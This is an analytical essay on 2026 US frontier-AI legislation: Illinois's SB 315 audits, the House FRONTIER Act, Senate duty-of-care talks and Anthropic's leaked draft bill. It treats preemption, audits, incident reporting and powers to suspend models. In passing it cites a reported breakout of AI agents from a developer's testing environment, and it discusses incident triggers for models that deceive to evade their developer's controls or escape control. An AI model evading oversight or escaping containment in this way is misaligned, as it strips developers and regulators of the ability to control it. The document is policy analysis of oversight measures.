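OpenAI's support for SB 3444 became widely known in April 2026 through news coverage, including Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, gave the bill a slim chance and cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His group had commissioned the poll, and few people would favor an exemption described so bluntly, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large margin.

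In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes her explaining that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 as a step toward matching state and national standards. She wrote that OpenAI had been "silent" on the shield and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

Part of this is plausible. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), an August 2025 letter to Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, discussed letting companies satisfy state law through federal and international frameworks, and SB 3444 contained a version of that idea. But the bill's summary listed the shield first and presented publication as a condition for obtaining it. OpenAI also testified for the bill, which Cunningham had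 called "an initiative of OpenAI", so the company cannot easily claim neutrality on the shield, the bill's main clause.

SB 3444 made little progress. As of April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed the bill's last action as an 18 February referral to the subcommittee on AI and social media. The law that Pritzker signed contains no liability shield.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

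OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI argued that the bill would help create a national standard aimed at the most capable models and the worst harms, while leaving smaller companies free to grow. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40 percent of the US market for AI, so a developer has good reason to follow their rules everywhere. Both companies already had to publish frameworks in California, so the audit was the main new requirement. The audit also lets a company show customers that it keeps its promises, and it holds less careful rivals to the same check.

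The American Innovators Network, the lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but the final text exempts any company with revenue of $500 million or less. His better argument was that the audit broke the understanding that three states would share one framework. OpenAI accepted this significant departure from uniformity even though it had praised uniformity earlier.

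Kudon also argued that $500 million would soon be a modest sum in a growing industry. That may be true, but a company that passes the threshold will be able to afford an auditor.

Nobody has explained publicly why California dropped its audits, so any comparison with Illinois is partly a guess. The strictness of the clause was probably not the deciding factor, because Illinois's is stricter. California's audits would have started in 2030 and given the state only a summary, while Illinois starts two years earlier and publishes the redacted report. Company support may have mattered more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the audits were removed, and SB 315 was probably the first state bill with audits that OpenAI had endorsed, according to Transformer. With two of the largest regulated companies in favor of SB 315, legislators could more easily discount trade groups' claims that the audits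 were unworkable.

OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation after SB 3444, as Transformer also suggested. The models had also become more worrying. Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. The May amendments then gave hesitant legislators an extra year, qualified auditors and trade secret protection. After the bill passed, even Build American AI, part of the same political network as the super PAC that had attacked Alex Bores in New York, expressed support, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

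Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a positive development but worried that modest standards could become "locked in as the long-term norm". Wisor expected the opposite, telling Transformer that stronger state laws would give safety advocates "a stronger hand to play" in bargaining over federal preemption.

Lawmakers used the second amendment to prepare for that bargaining. The 11 May text let the emergency agency accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reports. The final law extends this option to the whole act, but only if the federal rule includes third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A company could then satisfy both governments with one audit. The condition does not bind Congress, which can override the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it.

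## The House in summer 2026: from the Great American AI Act draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, shortly after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. On 23 July, they introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Both texts would preempt state laws, but unlike the 2025 moratorium, they would replace them with federal safety duties. Several of the bill's duties are stronger than the draft's, and it would let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model, but it lacks the draft's whistleblower protections and three-year limit on preemption.

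### Seven weeks of redrafting

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) ran to nearly 300 pages, but only its first title dealt with frontier models. The rest covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors asked for comments before formally introducing the bill. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

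The sponsors then dropped most of the package and rewrote the frontier provisions, without a vote on any of the changes. The same four colleagues, two from each party, backed both versions. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one of the four, Scott Peters of California, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. The announcement does not link any comment to a particular edit.

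### Companies with little revenue

The draft applied to a developer only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. A company that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would have had no duties under it. The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), removes the revenue minimum, so any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.

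The FRONTIER Act also replaces the draft's $500 million revenue test with two upper tiers, both based on revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The table applies both texts to four invented companies with steady revenue.

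| Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | Main duties in the June draft | Main duties in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | None | Model and incident reports |
| $100 million | $2 billion | Model and incident reports | The same, plus a safety framework and a compliance audit |
| $1 billion | $6 billion | Model and incident reports, a framework and licensed assessment | Model and incident reports, a framework and a compliance audit |
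| $20 billion | $50 billion | Model and incident reports, a framework and licensed assessment | All of these, including both kinds of outside check |

The bill adds the most duties for the second company, which would not need a safety framework under any of the three state laws because they set their revenue test at $500 million a year. The third company avoids licensed assessment, the bill's closest form of scrutiny, which applies only to the very largest developers.

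The higher tiers still depend partly on revenue. King objected that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and never count as very large. He asked Congress to apply the top tier to any company that passes either test. The same problem exists one tier down, where the first company in the table spends $3 billion and needs no safety framework, and applying that tier to companies that pass either test would fix it too.

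**The computing threshold.** The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It also requires the official to set each threshold where it best captures the developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. These provisions conflict if algorithms become more efficient, because capturing the same developers would then require a lower threshold.

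The draft gave no one the power to change the threshold, but it required annual recommendations to Congress on updating the definitions, which could have been to broaden or narrow them. The bill omits this requirement. King wanted the official to be able to raise or lower the threshold, and preferred to add a second test that would cover any model with high enough scores on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. An early version of California's SB 1047 had a similar test, which Wiener removed in June 2024.

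### Incident reports and daily fines

The draft copied California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. The bill cuts this to 72 hours, counted from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Both texts keep a 24-hour deadline for warning law enforcement about an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

The federal definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, because the state laws mostly require a report only if someone has been hurt, even when model weights are stolen. Both House texts require a report of any unauthorized access to the weights or any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill kept these triggers from the draft and shortened the deadline.

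The bill changed two other triggers. It added cases where a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It also replaced "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" with harm from a catastrophic risk. The old phrase was too broad. Every user who tricks a chatbot into breaking a rule has arguably made a safeguard fail, so Commerce could have received thousands of reports a day. But without that phrase, a company whose safeguards stop working may not have to report the failure. New York's June 2025 bill handled this better by covering only serious failures that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

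Neither text defines "loss of control". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, argued for the bill by citing that week's breakout of an AI system from its developer's testing environment (the incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face). Such a breakout would probably count as loss of control, but unless Congress adds a one-line definition to settle the question, a developer could argue that it had lost control only briefly or only of one copy.

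The bill would also require large developers to send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The draft had told the government to set up a channel for such reports but had not required anyone to use it. However, the draft had required each safety framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The bill's list of required contents leaves this out, though it still requires the company to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally.

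Both texts set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the draft, suggested that this might be less strict than the state laws, since New York and Illinois allow $3 million for later violations and don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That could be true for a company that broke several rules on one day, but the federal fine looks much larger for a single long-running failure. A developer that published no framework for 100 days could owe $100 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million unless a court counted the failure as several violations. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for the federal fines.

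### Audits of compliance and assessments of adequacy

The Great American AI Act draft gave all outside checking to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license. Every developer with revenue over $500 million would have had to hire one to verify that it complied with the law and to judge whether its safety measures were good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates these two jobs.

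Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework, but the auditor would not need a license. Much of this clause comes from the Illinois law, including the finding of whether a company "substantially complied" and the company's right to restrict note-taking. The bill improves on the Illinois law in one respect by requiring a developer that redacts a published report to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

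Only very large developers would need a licensed organization, and its job would go beyond anything in the state laws. It would judge whether the company's framework and practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The process has several steps:

1. An applicant for a license submits its methods and its staff's qualifications, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
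2. A very large developer hires a licensed organization and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the organization sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the organization has seven more to state whether that is adequate.
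5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The draft did not require these reports to be published. It also let developers impose "access limitations" on their assessors, but the bill deletes that phrase.

No step requires the developer to make the recommended corrections. It could reply that it will do nothing, receive a negative opinion, publish both and still comply with the section. The pressure to make corrections comes from publicity, the threat of an emergency order, and a possible negligence suit in which the report would be damaging evidence. If the organization concludes that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The draft had allowed seven days and sent the referral to the attorney general,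 who could sue.

The standard is also weaker than "acceptable" suggests. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model offers $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The benefits easily outweigh the expected loss of $1 billion. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $500 million in expected losses, but the definition does not require it. A court applying reasonable care would ask why the company had not bought the safeguard.

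Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, had a related objection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson argued that the bill lets companies with a strong incentive to release risky models do their own cost-benefit analysis. The outside assessors partly address this for the largest companies, but the developer still makes the decision.

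King expects competition to make the assessors good, because he argues that developers will avoid those with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which governments set goals and license private regulators to meet them. But developers have less reason to avoid an assessor that is fast, cheap and lenient. The pressure for rigor therefore has to come from the threat of losing a license, which depends on the new office noticing poor work. The bill does help, because an assessor can lose its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception gives assessors a reason to record problems in writing.

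Both texts also limit lawsuits against the assessors. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Few small organizations could survive a claim for hundreds of deaths, so without some protection perhaps nobody would apply to be an assessor. Unlike Illinois's SB 3444, neither text extends this protection to developers.

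The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. The Great American AI Act draft had only permitted regulations on risk thresholds and methods. The new requirement would partly fix the main weakness of the state laws, which let a company write a vague framework and then comply with it. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. But the section that creates the duty to publish a framework does not mention those requirements, and its fines apply only to violations of "this section". A court would probably connect the two, but adding "and the regulations under section 3(b)" would make the link explicit.

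### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 is the largest addition. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither the draft nor the three state laws contain a comparable power. It applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. The Secretary must hold the hearing and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order, with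 written findings, before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two could restrict a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding from current facts. Renewals are unlimited, but the Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed.

Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for ignoring one final order for its full term. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would cover modified versions of the suspended model, so a company could not escape it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

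Companies have reason to worry about provisional orders. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review one until a final order had replaced it. A company earning $20 billion a year from a suspended model could lose about $2.5 billion in revenue in 45 days, and if the Secretary then let the order lapse, a court might never review the decision. The bill limits this risk by barring a second provisional order on the same facts. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

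The trigger may also be broader than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is a year away. A Secretary could use that reading against a model just found to be capable of helping a novice make a pathogen, before anyone had tried. Given the section's title, a judge might still require something closer to an emergency. Defining the term by how soon the harm could occur would give companies and the government a clearer rule.

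The section would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop a president from using another law, without hearings or time limits, to shut down a company's model on safety grounds. But if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act, no other agency could restrict a model because of such a risk.

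The Secretary may not learn of an imminent catastrophic risk in time. Licensed assessors must refer such a risk, but they work only for the largest developers. Other developers' incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but has no stated duty to pass them on and no general power to subpoena a company's documents.

### Whistleblowers and an office without a budget

The draft protected employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who reported violations of federal law on AI. It also referred to the civil-service whistleblower statute, so it may have protected warnings about lawful but substantial dangers. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies included reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make workers sign away these protections,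 which had no expiry date.

The bill contains none of this. ARI said that it gave whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation, which is nearly right. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But a skipped safety test is not an incident, and nothing in the bill stops a company from firing an employee who reports either one. The bill depends heavily on companies' own reports, so this omission removes a good way of learning when those reports are false. Reinserting the draft's section, which was written to stand almost on its own, would solve the problem.

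The draft would have given most of the government's work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, along with special hiring authority for technical experts and fees from assessors and large developers. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, but an authorization makes an appropriation easier to obtain.

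The bill gives the work to the new Under Secretary, a position it creates in one line of the definitions, and never mentions CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the bill, points out that the bill gives the office no authorized funding or special hiring authority, and that its fees can cover only the register of large developers. The Secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates and the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, assessors and modifications, while also setting up the channel for incident reports.

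King doubted that a new office could do this faster than CAISI, and his doubt seems justified. He also wanted Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, though he thought it could do so outside the FRONTIER Act. Another House bill, H.R. 9363, would charter a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department, according to a June text from the House Science Committee (2026). Even if that bill passed, the FRONTIER Act would need a clause connecting the center to the Act's own Under Secretary.

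### Preemption of fewer laws, with no end date

The draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It preserved general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on what happens at or after a model's release. FPF noted that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. For example, if a state required a chatbot company to test its product for harm to children before release, the company and the state could disagree over whether the law regulated development or the product.

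The FRONTIER Act instead bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and assessments, and incident reporting. It preserves general laws, most rules for companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own AI systems. Unlike the draft, it does not name common-law claims, but negligence law should survive as a general law because it applies to everyone.

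The draft and the bill differ most clearly on state laws that do something other than require information. The draft would have overridden a state order to protect model weights from theft during training, because such an order specifically regulates development. Under the bill, the state could argue that security is outside the three preempted subjects of disclosure, audits and incident reporting. SB 53's protections for employees would probably survive for the same reason. Even a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped in 2025, does not clearly fall within the three subjects, although a court might decide that it conflicts with the federal suspension power.

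In three places the clause is less precise than its list suggests.

The first is the word "new". King describes the bill as overriding new state rules, and the sponsors' summary uses the same word but adds that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which already exist. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and "enforce" suggests that existing laws are covered too. California could argue that duties it enacted in 2025 are not new, and litigation over the word might last years.

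The incident-reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without requiring that the incident relate to a catastrophe. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic model to report errors that had injured patients, the developer could argue that the federal law overrides the requirement. ARI warned that drafting problems might extend preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. ARI did not specify which language it meant, but this clause fits its description. Inserting the word "catastrophic" would narrow the clause.

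The third problem is that preemption protects the developers of all AI models, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trained a specialized biology model with a hundredth of that computation would owe no federal duties, and no state could make it disclose how it managed the risk of a catastrophe. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more companies would be in this position.

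Preemption, however, lasts longer in the bill than in the draft. In the draft, the federal duties on developers and the override of state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and state laws would then have become enforceable again. The bill has no expiry date for either, so state laws stay overridden unless Congress acts.

One advantage of a permanent statute is that few people would found an assessment organization under a law that might end in three years, especially when clients would not have to hire it until the second year. This supports making the federal duties permanent, but not the preemption. If only the preemption expired, developers would have to ask Congress to renew it every few years, and safety advocates could ask for stronger duties in exchange. Under the bill, a developer satisfied with weak federal rules only has to keep Congress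 from changing them.

### A year between state and federal duties

The preemption clause has no start date, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, the federal schedule would be as follows.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Preemption, emergency orders, reports on new models, 24-hour warnings to law enforcement |
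| By 30 June 2027 | The channel for 72-hour incident reports, and rules for frameworks and assessors |
| By 1 January 2028 | Safety frameworks, compliance audits and ownership statements |
| One year after the first licensed assessor can take clients | Licensed assessment of very large developers |

New York's law and most of Illinois's are also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and California's is already in force. If preemption covers existing laws, a large developer could remove its safety framework from its website on 2 January 2027, and no state or federal frontier-model law would penalize it until 2028.

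The last line of the table has no fixed date. The draft had required companies to hire a licensed assessor within a year, even if the government had licensed none. The bill sensibly corrects this by waiting for the first license. But if the Under Secretary lacked the staff to review applications until 2030, the duty to hire an assessor would begin in 2031, and states could not require similar assessments in the meantime. ARI made this point more generally, noting that the market for assessors would take years to set up while preemption would be immediate.

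The draft had the same one-year gap, and because it would have lasted only three years, its safety frameworks would have been compulsory for only two. Congress could easily write the bill to avoid this gap. It could override each type of state duty only when the matching federal duty took effect, and override state audit laws for very large developers only after a licensed assessor was available. Companies might object to following state rules for another year, but they already have to prepare for them.

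### If a court strikes down the federal duties

A company could also challenge the federal duties in court on First Amendment grounds. The duties mostly require companies to publish and report information, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order had already suggested that some state disclosure rules might violate the First Amendment.

When a court strikes down part of a statute, it must decide whether the rest can stand, which lawyers call severability. Courts usually keep the rest if it can work alone and Congress would still have wanted it. The bill has no severability clause and doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish safety frameworks, it might leave the preemption clause in force, and then neither the states nor the federal government could require them. The preemption clause has no expiry date, so this would last until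 Congress acted.

A judge might refuse to allow that result, since the sponsors plainly meant to replace state duties, not just abolish them. But the usual severability clause, which tells courts to preserve the rest of a law when they strike down part of it, would make the problem worse. The bill instead needs a clause that lets states enforce their own laws on a subject again if a court blocks the federal duty on it. This would also make companies more cautious about suing, because winning would bring back three state laws.

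### Reception and status

The revision won over some of the draft's critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin, who had summarized the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and now spoke for Encode, found the FRONTIER Act "meaningfully better" than the draft. Both judgments are easier to defend for the act's federal duties than for its preemption clause.

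King urged the House to pass the bill with his changes to the computing threshold and the test for very large developers. He considered its preemption well scoped, because conflicting state rules could force companies to build separate products for different states. The three frontier laws do not conflict in that way, so his argument is more persuasive when applied to laws other states might pass later.

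ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had fixed some of the problems public interest groups had raised. It still objected to the timing, breadth and permanence of preemption, the lack of whistleblower protection, and developers' control over release decisions. Amendments could address the first four objections without changing the bill's main structure. Addressing the last would require Congress to give someone other than the developer a say before release, which neither House text would do.

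The trade group TechNet repeated its call for a federal framework to evaluate national security risks. Its president, Linda Moore, called the June draft "a constructive starting point", a friendlier response than the group gave to Illinois's audits in May. The federal bill would also require audits, but it would give companies relief from state laws in return.

The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September, so neither committee had voted on any of these amendments.

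## Autumn 2026: competing federal drafts and new state bills

While the FRONTIER Act was pending in two House committees, senators negotiated a separate federal bill that would impose a duty of care on developers. The talks stalled in late September before the senators had published any text. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 7 December, California legislators introduced bills that would let the state suspend a model or limit the computing power a company uses for AI research.

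### The Senate's duty of care

Three senators led the negotiations: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz cancelled a markup he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

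The fullest account of its terms is a Reuters report of 11 September by Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. It relies mainly on unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist. A later version, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), adds one term, the commerce secretary's power to ask for proof. The senators themselves stated only a few positions publicly.

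| Term or position | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Developers must design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Two unnamed Senate aides |
| The commerce secretary can ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps | An unnamed aide and a lobbyist |
| The government can block an unsafe model, and the company can challenge this in federal court | Unnamed aide, lobbyist and other source |
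| States cannot enforce their own laws on certain risks from models | Two unnamed aides |
| The bill addresses biological and nuclear threats | Cruz, in a public post |
| Developers must work with government experts to test models | Klobuchar, in a statement |
| Scientists at the national laboratories test the most powerful models | Maria Cantwell, in a public post |

Neither House text contains a general duty of care. How much this one would require depends on wording that nobody outside the talks has seen. A duty to design models "with the goal of" preventing catastrophe would resemble a good-faith standard, while a duty to take reasonable steps would be closer to ordinary negligence. The Reuters reports include both ideas, but only in paraphrase. They also omit the penalty for a breach and whether an injured person could sue.

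According to the sources, the blocking power would let the government block a model without first going to court, and the company would have to sue to lift the block. If the court took six weeks to decide, the model would stay off the market until then. People could keep using the model during the case if the government had to persuade a court first. Negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

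Senators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with "government experts", which could include the Commerce Department's own AI safety researchers. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to check whether a model could help with sophisticated cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Her case is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is classified and the laboratories have it. But the laboratories would need enough staff to test every frontier model, or the tests would delay releases. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a wider split over how far the bill should go.

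*Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune supported rules for frontier models, saying "guardrails there make sense to me", but that President Trump saw no role for Congress. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October Cantwell released her own framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

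### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had published its own proposal for federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters outside the federal law's specific safety functions. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted existing state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's proposal. Anthropic then turned the proposal into bill text and shared it with a few congressional offices.

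This draft's terms are better documented than the Senate bill's because Politico published the text and Anthropic confirmed it. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

**Evaluators.** Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers and their models. These evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but would not need a license and could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

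Suppose one firm charges $5 million and tests a model for three months, while another charges $200,000 and reads the developer's documents for a week. If both could register, a developer that wanted only to comply would hire the second. The draft doesn't license evaluators, so the government couldn't stop the second firm by revoking its license. The draft would also never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since it would override state laws on the subject, only Congress could raise the standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

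The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Politico reported that the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. That list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, although Cruz and Cantwell had both named nuclear threats as a concern.

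Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the thresholds came directly from California law. California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to set the point below which the government cannot stop a model. Under this section, Commerce could not block a model even if it could prove that the model was about to enable an attack that would kill 40 people.

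### Why the draft could make a model harder to stop

Hashim wrote that the draft arguably makes it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make court orders restricting frontier models harder to obtain than under existing law. A bill that creates a new power to block models would seem to do the opposite. The critics' argument depends on what else the draft would change:

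1. At present, federal officials can try to use general laws against a dangerous model, and states can pass laws that let them suspend one. A state can also ask a court for an order under its general laws.
2. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no such explicit bar.
3. It would also bar federal agencies and officials other than Commerce from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.
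4. Commerce could not issue an order itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found.
5. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. If government scientists and the company's experts disagreed about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the judge would have to settle the matter from scratch.
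6. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would therefore replace several uncertain ways of stopping a model with a single one that is difficult and could be slow. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, not of first noticing the danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers on 1 March that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, completes its assessment on 22 March and reports on 25 March. If Commerce then needs two weeks to prepare its petition and the court needs three weeks to rule, the order would come on 29 April. Unless the judge granted a temporary order, the model would have stayed available for 59 days after the discovery.

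The argument is strongest for state powers, but mostly for powers that states don't yet have. None of the three state frontier-model laws currently lets a state suspend a dangerous model, and no state has tried using its general laws against one. The draft's larger effect would be to prevent states from passing stronger laws.

The argument is less certain for federal powers. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law that raised legal questions, so the extent of the government's current power is unclear. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, but that is hard to reconcile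 with the reported bar on other agencies and officials. A company could argue that an export restriction broad enough to force a model offline amounted to a suspension. A clause listing the powers that the draft preserves would settle this.

The instruction on harms matters less than Calvin's criticism implies. Commerce would have to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge losses before a judge could weigh the harm an order would cause, and few judges would ignore that risk. In a close case, however, a one-sided list of harms could affect the result. Adding "and the harm of denying the order" would correct the list.

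### The case for involving a judge

Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Lutnick's order gives some support to this argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the decision seemed "disconnected from a reasoned, transparent, and thorough process" and thought the episode strengthened the case for congressional legislation. A commerce secretary who could withdraw a product earning billions of dollars could also threaten to do so to win unrelated concessions from its maker. If the company gave in, courts that review only completed orders would have no order to review.

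Hashim read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Anthropic's concern about abuse may still be right, but its interest in limiting government power is a reason to check whether each safeguard is necessary.

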